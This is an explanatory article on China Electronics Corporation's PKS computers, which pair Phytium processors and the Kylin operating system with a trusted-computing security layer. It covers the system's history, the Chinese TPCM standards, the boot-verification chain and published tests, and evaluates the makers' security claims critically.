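# PKS: China Electronics Corporation's computing system of Phytium processors, Kylin software and built-in security

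## What is the PKS system, and where did it come from?

PKS is the state-owned China Electronics Corporation's (CEC) name for computers that combine a Phytium processor, the Kylin operating system and a layer of security functions that extends into both. The letters stand for Phytium, Kylin and Security (李, 姜 and colleagues, 2023, *基于PKS体系的终端性能场景验证方法研究*). CEC presents the combination as a domestic alternative to Intel processors and Microsoft Windows, and sells it mainly to government bodies and state-run industries.

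PKS is available as desktop PCs, laptops and servers, and organisations that don't want their own hardware can rent capacity from CEC's cloud service. China Greatwall, part of the CEC group, makes some of the hardware. Yang (2020), in *PC maker to boost use of Phytium processors*, reported its plan to mass-produce PCs with Phytium and Kylin. Outside firms build more specialised products. 陆, 田 and colleagues (2021), in *基于PKS体系的网络安全主机解决方案*, describe a PKS computer from their employer, the Beijing company Gemotech, that serves as the base for firewalls and intrusion-detection systems. Host machines for such security systems usually have foreign processors, firmware and operating systems, which Gemotech's engineers believe creates a risk of backdoors, vulnerabilities and a cut in supply.

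CEC launched its cloud service in September 2020, less than two weeks after the US Department of Defense put it on a list of companies with links to the Chinese military. Caixin's *As Washington Restricts Tech, State-Owned Giant Gets Into Cloud Computing* (2020) cites a source at a Chinese chip company who said that the country's cloud services ran mostly on Intel's x86 architecture and could be in trouble if Washington barred Intel from serving Chinese customers. PKS is one of CEC's offers under Xinchuang, China's programme for replacing foreign information technology with domestic products.

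A contract with CEC's cloud unit, 中国电子云, does not guarantee that a given workload runs on PKS. The unit's brochure *云可信 创未来*, from about 2021, describes a service on Phytium and Kylin with a security layer that extends from the hardware and firmware up to virtual machines, containers and applications. But the unit also sells a private-cloud version, CECSTACK, that can run on Huawei's Kunpeng chips, Hygon chips or ordinary x86 chips.

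### The three makers

The Chinese state formed CEC in May 1989 from companies that had belonged to the Ministry of Electronics Industry. By the end of 2020 it had more than 180,000 employees and annual revenue of 245.6 billion yuan, according to 中国电子云. Its security programme dates from 2011. In *China's largest IT company is key to national security* (Fan, 2016), Rui Xiaowu, then CEC's chairman, described a "network security systems project" that the company had run since that year to protect important information systems and critical networks.

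CEC dates the PK system, the forerunner of PKS, to 2011. According to the company's account in *China's first computer hardware and software standards issued in Hainan* (2020), CEC made network information security its main business that year, developed the Phytium processor and the Kylin operating system, and built a basic computer system from the two. This account combines several separate events, since Kylin was already ten years old in 2011 and the company Phytium did not yet exist. The year is better read as the start of CEC's programme than as the date a product was created.

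Phytium says it was founded in 2014 by CEC, the government of Tianjin's Binhai New Area, and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute. Its engineering work began earlier. BestHub, an aggregator of technical articles, traces it to 1999 at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, and says the team experimented with the x86, EPIC and SPARC processor designs before settling on Arm. BestHub is a weak source on its own, but its date fits Phytium's 2020 white paper *从端到云*, in which the company credits its processor team with more than 20 years of work.

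Kylin began at the same university in 2001, under a state research programme meant to make China independent of foreign technology. The early versions drew heavily on FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system. In 2006 an anonymous student compared the two systems' kernels, or core programs, and found them 99.45 percent alike. At a conference later that year, one of Kylin's developers confirmed that it was based on FreeBSD. Kylin switched to the Linux kernel with version 3.0. In 2010 the university and the company China Standard Software agreed to launch a further version, NeoKylin, for government offices, defence and energy.

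CEC merged the two firms behind these systems, China Standard Software and Tianjin Kylin Information, to form Kylin Software. China Daily (2020) identifies both firms as CEC affiliates. Xinhua's *Chinese software developer launches new operating system* (2020) says Kylin Software was founded in March 2020, while Intel dates the merger to January.

### What each letter contributes

Phytium supplies the processor. A processor's instruction set is the fixed set of elementary commands it can carry out, and programs compiled for one instruction set do not run directly on another. Phytium uses the Arm instruction set, under what it describes as a permanent licence to the version called ARMv8, and designs its own cores, the circuits that execute the commands. Using Arm gives Phytium access to a large stock of existing software but ties the company to a foreign design. In 科技日报's *“中国架构”全链条,自主让云端更安全*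 (2020), a Science and Technology Daily report on the cloud launch, CEC's vice-president Chen Ximing said that Phytium's people had written every line of code and drawn the design plans themselves. That may be true of the cores, but not of the instruction set, which Arm designed.

Kylin supplies the operating system, which manages the computer's memory, files, devices and programs. Kylin is a Linux system, so much existing Linux software can run on it once it has been adapted to the processor. Phytium reports that Android apps also run on its Linux machines. CEC chose to pair Kylin with Phytium's processors, but each can be used without the other. Phytium's processors also support open-source Linux systems, and the current Kylin runs on Intel and AMD processors and eight Chinese ones, according to Red Hot Cyber's *China unveils KylinOS11 with AI integration* (2025).

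The S is harder to pin down, because it is spread over several components. Chen gave the clearest list in a speech of April 2021, which 张 (2021), in *积极推动自主安全计算体系结构迭代创新*, reported for the newspaper China Electronics News. By his account S consists of:

- a trusted core, which is a processor core set aside for security work;
- trusted firmware, firmware being the built-in software that starts a computer before the operating system loads;
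- a trusted operating system;
- a trusted software base, the software that carries out checks and applies security policy.

In a PKS computer, Chen said, the trusted part starts before the ordinary operating system does.

Other CEC accounts define S more broadly. At the cloud launch, Chen also included a control chip, made by the CEC-backed company Montage Technology, that sits between processor and memory and is supposed to stop attacks through the memory. The same Science and Technology Daily report also includes Qi An Xin, a cybersecurity company in which CEC invested in 2019 (3.7 billion yuan, according to Caixin). Tang Lu, a CEC manager, went further in undated slides (唐, in *数字CEC*). One diagram shows eight "security control points" in PKS and places Qi An Xin's control centre next to the centre that manages the trusted components. Chen's four parts are the narrow meaning of S, and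 the more useful one, because they belong to the computer itself, whereas a customer could buy Qi An Xin's services for almost any computer.

### The basic ideas of trusted computing

The word "trusted" in Chen's list has a technical sense. Trusted computing is a set of techniques that a computer uses to check its own software for departures from code that somebody has approved. A conventional antivirus program instead searches for code known to be malicious.

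Its basic operation is measurement. Before a piece of code runs, the computer calculates the code's hash, a short, fixed-length number that works as a fingerprint. Identical code always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit in practice gives a different one. The computer can then compare the hash with a stored reference value. A match means the code is the same as when someone recorded that value.

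Every software update requires new reference values, which is one reason to check signatures as well. The software's maker uses a secret key to produce a digital signature from the software's hash. The computer holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this code, but a signed program with a security hole will still pass the check.

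The component that does the checking could itself have been altered, so designers arrange the checks in a chain. Each component verifies the next one before handing over control. For example, firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program then checks the kernel. The chain has to start with something that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. The root usually sits in hardware or in unchangeable memory, because an attacker who can alter it can defeat every check that follows.

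The international standard component for this work is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and measurements. Software cannot simply write a value of its choosing into a TPM's measurement registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement).

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order, so a program that runs late in the start-up cannot erase the record of one that ran earlier. Another computer can request the value, signed by the TPM, and use it to judge what the machine has loaded. The TPM records the measurements that other components send it but does not act on them, so another part of the system has to decide whether to stop a machine whose measurements look wrong.

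Phytium's 2020 white paper describes both a design with a TPM and one that follows Trusted Computing 3.0, the Chinese approach from which PKS takes its security layer. In Trusted Computing 3.0, a separate protective system actively checks the main computer as it starts and while it runs. Phytium's version turns some of the processor's cores into trusted cores with their own resources, which ordinary programs cannot access. A built-in cryptographic module speeds up Chinese encryption algorithms. The trusted cores verify each stage of start-up and then keep measuring the applications that the user runs.

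### From PK to PKS

CEC seems to have added the S to the name in 2020. Its PK System Standard, issued on 29 December 2019, already covered security, but the name was still "PK". After the cloud launch of 9 September 2020, Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) described the service as PK with an added "S-Security". The earliest dated use of "PKS" that can be found came a few days later, on 21 September, in a People's Daily (人民日报) article on the same launch, *把好云端“安全门”* (2020). The article describes the PKS security system as a combination of Phytium, Kylin, trusted management and network protection.

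Tang's slides may be somewhat older. Tang says CEC had spent nine consecutive years in the Fortune Global 500, and the cloud unit's brochure gives eleven years up to the 2021 ranking. If both counts start from the same year, the slides predate the 2020 ranking, published that August. Earlier uses may well exist.

The older name, PK, remained in use alongside PKS. Tang uses both. Chen also used both in April 2021, confusingly applying "PK system" to the whole combination of processor, operating system and security, and "PKS" to the security design within it. That December, at a conference with PKS in its title, he looked back on "ten years of PK" and in the same speech called PKS the foundation for digital government and business, as 环球网's *解码政企数字化转型之道* (2021) reported. In another brochure, 中国电子云 advertises a "PKS native cloud". 李 and colleagues, who published work on PKS in 2023, included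 a Hainan provincial laboratory for key technologies of the PK system among their affiliations. A CEC text that mentions only PK may therefore describe a computer with or without the security layer. The text's list of security functions, if it has one, is a safer guide than the name.

### The products on sale in 2026

Both the processors and the operating system have changed generation since the name appeared.

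| Component | Around 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor | FT-2000/4: 4 cores, 2.6–3.0 GHz | D3000: 8 cores, 2.5 GHz |
| Server processor | S2500: 64 cores, 2.0–2.2 GHz | S5000C-E, sold in an 80-core server |
| Operating system | Kylin V10 (August 2020) | KylinOS V11 (August 2025) |

KylinOS V11 is the first commercial operating system in China to use version 6.6 of the Linux kernel, according to Wu (2025). It includes an AI assistant and tools for encrypting file transfers, blocking screenshots and shredding files. These tools protect documents and are different from the start-up and run-time checks that make up the S (security) in PKS.

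Phytium named the D3000 and the S5000 as planned products in its 2020 white paper. 快科技's *国产CPU再下一城！飞腾腾锐D3000狂揽国有银行超13万台大单* (2026), a report on a large order from a state-owned bank, gives a multi-core score of 5,850 for the D3000 desktop chip on the Geekbench 6 speed test. It calls this a 2.5-fold improvement on the previous generation and close to a tenth-generation Intel Core i5, a chip family from 2019 and 2020. Phytium had also compared the much slower FT-2000/4 with "Intel Core i5" without giving a generation, but it must have meant a considerably older one.

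快科技's *国产CPU首次大规模进入安平行业！飞腾S5000C-E拿下近3000台订单* (2026) reported in August that servers with the S5000C-E had won an order from the public-safety sector. China Greatwall uses the same processor in a new server, and uses the D3000M, a mobile version of the D3000 desktop chip, in a laptop. Phytium (2026) announced both machines and advertised the server's support for the Phytium Security Platform Architecture (PSPA), its own specification for security functions in its processors. It did not mention PKS or Kylin in the announcement. The D3000 supports PSPA 2.0. PSPA covers only the processor's part of the security layer, so a buyer who wants a full PKS computer would still have to ask about the firmware, the operating system and the trusted software base.

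## Which standards does PKS rest on?

PKS rests on two sets of standards with different purposes. CEC wrote one so that parts and programs from different makers would work together in a PK computer. The other is China's trusted-computing standards, which any manufacturer can use. CEC doesn't distinguish between the two in its publicity, partly because its own standards also cover security. But compatibility doesn't show that a computer is secure, since a computer can work with every approved printer without ever checking its own firmware.

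### CEC's compatibility standards

CEC launched the "PK System Standard (2019 Edition)" in Hainan on 29 December 2019, after two years of work. According to *China's first computer hardware and software standards issued in Hainan*, it contains 15 standards in four categories. They cover reference frames, reference boards, operating systems, peripheral interfaces, engineering services and security. CEC wanted to end mismatches in interfaces, parameters and product versions, both among its own products and with those of outside firms. Without written standards, a scanner that works with one Phytium computer may fail on another, because the new platform lacks the decades of shared conventions that makers of Intel and Windows computers rely on.

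The same article calls the collection China's first computer hardware and software standard with completely independent intellectual property. Both "first" and "completely independent" are doubtful, because China already had a national standard for the functions and interfaces of trusted motherboards, GB/T 29827, from 2013, and Phytium's processors use Arm's instruction set.

CEC also planned a 2020 edition that would be compatible with cloud computing, virtualisation, big data, the internet of things and artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether that edition appeared. According to 张, Chen Ximing counted 34 company standards and five group standards for the PK system in his April 2021 speech, but Chen did not list them or mention an edition. A company standard applies to a firm's own products, while a group standard comes from an industry association and is voluntary.

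### The argument for Trusted Computing 3.0

The leading advocate of Trusted Computing 3.0 is Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain the number with a three-stage history. Trusted Computing 1.0 was about reliability, which engineers improved by finding faults and adding backup components. Version 2.0 arrived with the TPM, developed by the Trusted Computing Group, which IEEE's *Trusted computing* describes as an industry consortium dating from 2003. Shen and colleagues object that the TPM left the computer's underlying design unchanged, and that active defence is difficult because that design took no account of security.

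Shen and colleagues also criticise ordinary security products because many run on the platform they are supposed to protect, so an attacker can easily bypass them. They want computers to have "active immunity" instead. Just as the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones, a computer should recognise approved code and reject everything else in real time.

This requires a dual architecture, in which the protective system has its own hardware and software. Its central component is the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the main processor and checks the start-up firmware (BIOS).

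Shen and colleagues overstate what active immunity can do when they write that it prevents attackers from using vulnerabilities. An attacker can often exploit a vulnerability in an approved program without altering the program's file. Checks on a program while it runs may catch some of these attacks, but the paper reports no experiment that measures how many. As evidence, Shen and colleagues cite only deployments that they call successful, including one in the control system of the national power grid.

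### What the trusted-computing standards require

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 38638-2020* (2020) sets out the overall design. It requires the TPCM to run before any other component. The TPCM then initiates measurements of the BIOS and the host's basic software, and uses the results to control the host. It can use a TCM, a TPM or other algorithms for cryptography, so a Chinese TPCM and an international TPM can be used in the same computer.

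The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021) covers the TPCM itself, which it defines as a combination of hardware, software and firmware working in parallel with the host's. The module must provide active measurement, active control, verification, encryption and reporting. It needs four interfaces:

- one to the host, which gives it access to the host's memory, firmware, and input and output;
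- one to the trusted software base;
- one to a management centre, which supplies security policies and reference values;
- one to the TCM.

The standard also has requirements for access control, audit records, data protection, physical protection and a self-check after power-on. It allows a disabled state in which the module responds only to queries and to the command that enables it. So a computer may contain a TPCM that isn't checking anything, and buyers have reason to ask whether the module is enabled.

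The trusted software base has its own standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 37935-2019* (2019). It divides the work among several mechanisms. One takes measurements, another judges them using a library of reference values, and a third controls what happens next. The standard sets separate workflows for start-up and normal running. The National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) specifies the interface for the TCM.

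| Standard | Subject | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 37935-2019 | Trusted software base | 30 August 2019 | 1 March 2020 |
| GB/T 38638-2020 | Overall architecture | 28 April 2020 | 1 November 2020 |
| GM/T 0012-2020 | TCM interface | 28 December 2020 | 1 July 2021 |
| GB/T 40650-2021 | TPCM | 11 October 2021 | 1 May 2022 |

CEC was using the name PKS by September 2020, more than a year before the TPCM standard came out. The first PKS computers could have followed the idea of a TPCM, and perhaps drafts of the standard, but not its final text. The "T" in the standards' numbers means that they are recommendations, so manufacturers don't have to follow them.

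Companies in the CEC group helped write the standards. Huada Semiconductor, a CEC chip company, is the first listed drafter of GB/T 40650-2021, the TPCM standard, and China Standard Software, later part of Kylin Software, worked on GB/T 37935-2019. Phytium is not listed as a drafter of either. Alibaba, the server maker Inspur and the processor company Zhaoxin, all outside the CEC group, also worked on the TPCM standard.

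### How a TPCM differs from a TPM

In a computer with a TPM, a small piece of start-up code on the host takes the first measurement, as Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes. The Chinese standards assign that measurement to the TPCM instead.

| | TPM | TPCM |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a measurement | Code on the host | The TPCM |
| What runs first | The host's start-up code | The TPCM |
| Access to the host | Only to data that the host sends | To memory, firmware, and input and output |
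| After a failed check | The TPM keeps the record, and other software or another computer decides | The TPCM can intervene |
| Cryptography | Built in | From a TCM, a TPM or other algorithms |

The comparison slightly understates the protection on computers with a TPM, because most of them do not rely on the TPM alone. With secure boot, which Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* presents alongside measured start-up, the computer authenticates each layer of software from a hardware root of trust and can block any layer that fails. The TPM can also withhold a stored key when the measurements are wrong, which may leave an encrypted disk locked. The advantage of a TPCM is that it checks the system from outside and can continue doing so after start-up.

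The standards also differ in scope. ISO/IEC's *Information technology trusted platform module library architecture* offers some guidance on the surrounding computer but sets requirements only for the TPM. The Chinese standards also cover the motherboard, the software base and network connections. This makes it easier to specify a whole computer, but manufacturers have more to build and testers have more to examine.

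*Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Shen co-authored, describes the current design. In its version for desktop computers and other terminals, the TPCM chip and the components it has to check receive power first. The TPCM measures the environment in which the main processor will run, and it controls the processor's power supply and the initial settings of the devices. Trust then spreads step by step through the rest of the start-up. Controlling the power supply gives the TPCM a stronger defence than running early in the start-up sequence would, because a processor without power cannot run an attacker's code.

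The paper is hardly a neutral assessment of the design. Huang Jianhui, one of its authors, is the first person named among the drafters of GB/T 40650-2021. The paper's Chinese record, *基于TPCM可信根的双体系可信终端计算架构*, gives one of Huang's affiliations as Shanghai Suanshi Technology, which also helped draft the standard.

### Does Classified Protection 2.0 make trusted verification compulsory?

The trusted-computing standards are only recommendations, but China's cybersecurity rules give manufacturers a reason to follow them. Classified Protection 2.0 sorts information systems into five levels by the harm that damage to them would cause. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), in force since 1 December 2019, contains the requirements for levels 1 to 4. A level 3 system should withstand organised outside groups, and a level 4 system should withstand hostile organisations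 with a state's resources.

Level 3 applies to government, finance, healthcare, energy and critical infrastructure, according to Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*. The Ministry of Public Security enforces the scheme through compulsory registration and regular assessments by licensed testers. Further instructions went to central ministries and centrally owned state enterprises in 2020 (in English in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System*, 2020). CEC seeks PKS customers among the same organisations.

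The standard's "trusted verification" clauses describe devices that use a root of trust to check their boot program and system software, and that raise an alarm if something has changed. At levels 1 and 2 a device "may" do this, whereas the neighbouring clauses use "shall". At level 2 the checks also cover important settings and communication programs, and the results go to a security management centre. The clauses for levels 3 and 4 extend the checks to programs while they run, but still use "may".

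Trusted verification is optional at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, the clauses on malware let an organisation choose between active-immunity verification and other technical measures against malicious code. The firm obligation comes at level 4, where those clauses require active-immunity verification.

Even the optional clauses can affect an organisation's assessment. *GB/T 28448—2019* (2019), the companion standard for assessors, repeats the word "may" but still has the assessor check whether the device verifies its software and raises an alarm. If either function is missing, the item counts as failed or only partly met. An organisation that wants a clean assessment therefore has a reason to buy the technology even where it is not required to.

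At level 3, assessors have to establish whether an organisation's protection against malware is effective, but the check is not very demanding if the organisation uses trusted verification. They interview the security administrator about whether any malware attack has occurred. An administrator who knows of no attack may have missed one, so that answer is weak evidence that the verification works well. If the organisation uses conventional anti-malware products, assessors have to find out about updates to the malware library, the analysis of intercepted code and any large outbreaks.

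The trusted-verification clauses call only for a root of trust, so they do not oblige an organisation to buy PKS or even a TPCM. But at level 3, assessors also check that the Chinese authorities have approved the cryptographic products, which probably favours a computer with a TCM over one with an imported TPM.

### TPCMs from other manufacturers

Huawei competes with PKS under the same standards. In servers with its Kunpeng processors, it builds a TPCM into the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip with its own processor and power supply that administrators use to monitor and restart a server remotely. The BMC is a convenient place for the TPCM because it already starts before any other component. According to Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, the module measures the BIOS and the boot loader before the main processor can execute anything. If a later check fails, the TPCM can stop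 a process, block a software module, disable a processor core or restart the server. Huawei reports an enhanced-level security certification for the design but gives no test results.

The arrangement is also cheap because every server needs a management chip, so Huawei can add a TPCM without an expansion card or other extra hardware. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* states that the same hardware can support the TPM, TCM and TPCM standards. The Linux system openEuler works with a TPCM on one of Huawei's TaiShan servers. According to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, a TPCM can be a card, a chip or a block of circuits inside another chip. This allows for Phytium's approach, which puts the trusted cores in the main processor.

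The management-chip design has had its own specification since 1 July 2025, *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范* (中关村可信计算产业联盟, 2025). It is a group standard from the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, which dates from 2014 and promotes Trusted Computing 3.0. Huawei, Inspur and Phytium were among the drafters, so Phytium helped standardise a design that its competitor sells. The standard requires the TPCM to run on a separate core of the management chip. The TPCM can access all of the host's resources, but the host can access the TPCM only through a secure channel. In March 2026 the alliance completed a draft reference architecture for trusted defence in depth and released it for comment.

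The 2025 specification also makes the difference between a TPCM and a TPM look smaller. The protective system checks the BIOS directly before the host starts. After that, it relies on agents, which are small programs in the host's BIOS, boot loader and operating system, to collect the data for each measurement. In a sample interface in the appendix, the host sends the hash of a boot loader or kernel to the protective system and then requests the verdict, "success" or "fail". A TPM also gets its hashes from the host. The TPCM can also judge the hash and have the agent act on the verdict, and an earlier stage has already checked each agent. But an attacker who takes over an agent after that check could make it send the hash of a clean file.

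## How does a PKS computer check itself, and what have tests shown?

Phytium builds its TPCM into the main processor. A TPCM on a separate chip can keep the main processor powered off until it finishes its first checks, but one inside the processor can't. Its protection therefore depends on which code the processor runs first and how well the chip separates security code from everything else.

Phytium's 2020 white paper explains both for the network-security version of the four-core FT-2000/4. Another Phytium white paper, published in August 2020 and covering embedded systems, lists eight versions of this chip. Only two are network-security versions: a standard one at 2.6 GHz and an industrial one at 2.2 GHz that tolerates −40 to 105 °C. A computer with one of the other six may lack some of the functions below.

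### From power-on to the operating system

When the user switches the computer on, its software starts in this order:

1. The Phytium Boot ROM, a program fixed in the chip, runs first and verifies the signature on the Phytium Base Firmware.
2. The base firmware verifies the third-party firmware, which does the work of a PC's BIOS. Kunlun and Baiao are among the suppliers.
3. The third-party firmware verifies the operating system before starting it.

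The boot ROM is the root of trust, and each later step needs a public key to verify the next signature. The white paper doesn't explain who issues these keys, or how an owner could revoke one if the matching secret key were stolen. The base firmware, third-party firmware and operating system can come from three different companies, and anyone who stole one company's secret key could sign malicious code in its name.

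Phytium gives power stations as its example of the chain in use. Their distributed control systems include workstations, operator stations and management computers, which Phytium describes as weak points for information security. Phytium and its partners built all three with the network-security FT-2000/4. According to the white paper, the computers measure and authenticate all code and data they load during start-up. But the white paper describes signature checks only as far as the third-party firmware, so the claim holds for the operating system only if that firmware checks it. Phytium gives no results from a working power station.

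A signature check can stop a bad component, but it doesn't leave a record that another computer can inspect later. A TPM keeps one in the form of a hash chain, as Huawei describes for trusted boot. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values, the rule is:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

If the register starts at zero, the sequence for a Phytium computer would be:

- r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(base firmware))
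- r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(third-party firmware))
- r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(operating system))

If an attacker has altered the third-party firmware, r₂ is already wrong when the altered code takes control, because the base firmware measures that code before it runs. The altered code could send a false measurement of the operating system, but to avoid detection it would need a value that turns the wrong r₂ into the expected r₃, which is practically impossible to find with a sound hash function.

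Phytium's white paper describes start-up as a series of signature checks and doesn't give this formula. A computer with a standard TPM 2.0 could also keep a hash chain, but the white paper doesn't specify which components Phytium's version would record.

### Two ways to share the processor

Once the operating system is running, the processor runs protected security code in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the user's system and applications in a rich execution environment (REE). Phytium offers two designs, which divide the processor between these environments differently.

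| | TPCM design | TPM 2.0 design |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the cores | One core for the TEE, three for the REE | Cores switch between REE and TEE on demand |
| Communication | Software interrupts and shared memory | A special instruction in the REE starts the switch |
| Checks during operation | The TPCM software measures the user's system on its own initiative | A management suite and run-time protection software measure the system |
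| Intended for | Users with high security requirements | Users who care more about speed |

With one of four cores set aside, a job that takes three minutes when spread evenly over all four would take four minutes on the remaining three. A program that uses only one core would run at about the same speed.

On a 64-core server processor, one security core is only 1.6 percent of the total. A busy server would probably need more than one, because a single core may not keep up with checking everything the other 63 run. If the server needed one security core for every three ordinary ones, security would again take up 25 percent of the cores.

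The TPM 2.0 design uses processor time only when there is security work to do. If that work took 2 percent of processor time, the overhead would be 2 percent plus the time lost in switching. Phytium's white paper includes no measurements of either design's overhead.

The TPCM design needs more resources than the TPM 2.0 design, but it is independent of the user's system. In the TPM 2.0 design, the user's system requests the switch when it needs a secure operation, so an attacker who controls that system could stop making requests. A timer that forces a switch would help, but Dong, Ding and colleagues (2020) explain in *Design and Implementation of TPM/TCM with Active Trust Based on TEE* that TrustZone, Arm's technology for TEEs, was meant to let the two environments take turns on a processor. If the security code runs for too long, the user's system may miss interrupts, the signals devices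 send when they need the processor to respond. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by running the two environments on separate cores, much as Phytium does in its TPCM design.

Separate cores still have to communicate, and Dong and colleagues warn that malicious software with high privileges can interfere with the channel between the user's system and the TEE. The shared memory in Phytium's TPCM design is an obvious target, so the security software has to treat everything it reads there as potentially malicious.

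Storage is another weak point. Phytium's TPM 2.0 design keeps the roots of trust for storage and reporting in encrypted form on the motherboard, outside the processor. Encryption stops an attacker from reading them but not from erasing them. Dong and colleagues raise the same concern about TrustZone systems in general, and protect the stored data with secret values derived from tiny physical differences between chips.

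### PSPA and the newer processors

Both designs build on the Phytium Security Platform Architecture (PSPA). Phytium's *飞腾的 2021*, a company brochure, presents PSPA 1.0 as part of the Dongting desktop platform of June 2021, which also includes a companion chip for graphics and additional connections. For the D3000M laptop processor, Phytium advertises PSPA 2.0 with Chinese cryptographic algorithms and a hardware-based TEE. The network-security FT-2000/4 already had both, so it is unclear what version 2.0 adds. It is also unclear whether the newer processors set aside a core in the same way. If the eight-core D3000 did, it would set aside 12.5 percent of its cores.

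PSPA covers only the processor's part of the security layer, and the computer's maker still has to set up software that uses it. Phytium's *Fortifying the Digital Foundation for Smart Civil Aviation* nonetheless says PSPA 2.0 gives airport systems "impregnable" protection from the chip up to the applications.

EVOC, a Chinese maker of industrial computers, sells a network-security machine with Phytium's eight-core D2000 processor. According to EVOC's *NPC-5118-FT 国产化网络安全应用平台*, the machine supports trusted computing with a TPM or TCM module, but only after separate adaptation. A buyer could therefore have a Phytium computer that doesn't use trusted computing.

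### An altered boot file and a flawed program

Chen Ximing made a much stronger claim for PKS in his April 2021 speech, where 张 reported him saying that starting the trusted part before the operating system solves the problem of network security at the root. Two examples show how far that is true.

In the first case, an attacker gains administrator rights and replaces the operating system's kernel with a version that hides a spying program. At the next start, the third-party firmware calculates the new kernel's hash. The maker's signature matches only the old hash, so the check fails and the firmware can refuse to start the kernel. If the attacker had altered the third-party firmware instead, the base firmware would have detected the change one step earlier.

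This is an advantage over security software that runs inside the operating system it protects. In Phytium's TPM 2.0 design, however, a computer that fails a check might still start if its security policy is lenient. An attacker could also install an old kernel with a known security hole, since its signature is still valid. Preventing this requires a record of the oldest acceptable version, which the white paper doesn't mention.

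In the second example, the attacker doesn't alter any file. The computer has a correctly signed document viewer with a programming error, and the attacker sends the user a document that exploits the error. The viewer passes every signature check because its file is exactly what the maker approved. When the user opens the document, the attacker takes control of the viewer in memory and can read any file the user can read.

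The start-up checks can't stop this attack, so Chen's claim is too strong. It's also too broad, because many network attacks don't depend on altered software. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password uses approved programs in the normal way, and a flood of traffic can make a server unavailable even if all its software is intact.

Checks during operation can help in the second example. In Phytium's design, the TPCM can read the user's memory directly, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on reports from an agent in the user's system. It might detect that the attacker has changed the viewer's code in memory, or block the attacker from starting a second program that isn't on the approved list.

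But some attacks change neither the code nor the list of running programs. An attacker can run pieces of the viewer's own code in an order its makers never intended, and every piece will still match its reference value. The TPCM would then have to recognise the behaviour as abnormal, which is much harder than comparing hashes.

Timing also matters. Suppose the TPCM checks a piece of code every T seconds, and an attacker alters it at a random moment for d seconds, where d is shorter than T. The chance that a check falls within the alteration is

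d / T.

If checks run once a minute, they have a 5 percent chance of catching an alteration that lasts three seconds. More frequent checks raise that chance but take more of the security core's time. Phytium doesn't state an interval in its white paper.

In the TPCM design, a failed check during operation can trigger an alarm or automatic intervention, depending on the policy. In a power station's control system, shutting down a program over a false alarm could cause an outage, so the operator might prefer a warning, even though this would give a real attacker more time.

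### What the tests measured

In *The solution of network security host machine based on PKS system*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2021) compared a PKS security host with hosts based on other processor architectures. They concluded that the PKS host met the functional and performance requirements of network-security products and achieved trusted computing. All four were Gemotech engineers testing a host they had designed, and Phytium lists the company among its partners. Their conclusion supports using PKS for a firewall, but it doesn't show that the host matches the fastest Intel machine or how well it withstands an attack.

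Phytium's white paper on embedded systems contains more detailed speed figures for a network-security platform with a Phytium processor. Guangdong Hanwei, another partner, supplied the design, and Phytium says the results come from tests by security companies. IPv4 and IPv6 are the two versions of the internet's addressing system.

| Measure | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network throughput, both directions | 60.8 Gbit/s | 59.8 Gbit/s |
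| Application throughput, one direction | 13.0 Gbit/s | 13.1 Gbit/s |
| New TCP connections per second | 350,000 | 330,000 |
| Simultaneous TCP connections | 12 million | 12 million |

These numbers are hard to apply to a particular computer. The white paper's example of the platform is an FT-2000/4 board with ten one-gigabit network ports, which together can carry at most 20 Gbit/s, counting both directions. The machine that reached 60.8 Gbit/s must therefore have had extra network cards or a different board. Phytium notes that results vary with the configuration, but doesn't say which one produced these figures or whether the trusted-computing functions were on. If one core in four had been running security checks, the results might have been lower.

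The closest thing to a test of the security layer itself is a prototype that Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *TeTPCM*. They built a TPCM from the TEE and other built-in circuits of a Phytium processor to avoid the extra boards and chips that have limited the use of trusted computing. They compared it experimentally with a general-purpose trusted-computing chip and report high performance and good scalability without additional hardware, but the abstract gives no numbers for these advantages. The prototype makes Phytium's approach more plausible because it shows that a TPCM can work inside one of the company's processors, but it doesn't establish how the TPCM in a commercial PKS computer performs.

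Huang Chenlin worked on both the prototype and the 2020 design by Dong and colleagues. Dong's team, mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, tested its design on a HiKey board, an Arm development computer without a Phytium processor. The design's cryptographic functions ran faster than those of common TPMs, but the claim that it is as secure as a hardware TPM rests on theoretical analysis. Work on Phytium's processors and Kylin began at the same university, so its researchers have ties to both.

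Two further studies deal with PKS desktop and laptop computers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Research on terminal function scenario verification method based on PKS system*, compared two ways of finding faults in three Chinese-made computers. The conventional method tests one function at a time, such as the control panel or a single application. The new method follows a sequence of tasks a user might carry out, which can reveal problems that appear only when several programs work together. The new method found problems more efficiently, and those problems were more valuable to fix.

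The team says the change was needed because PKS computers were spreading from government offices to other industries, whose employees expected them to be convenient and efficient as well as usable. In the companion study, *Research on scenario verification method of terminal performance based on PKS system* (2023), the researchers applied the same idea to speed. They argue that existing performance tests, designed mostly for foreign equipment, miss problems in Chinese computers, and report that their own method is more thorough.

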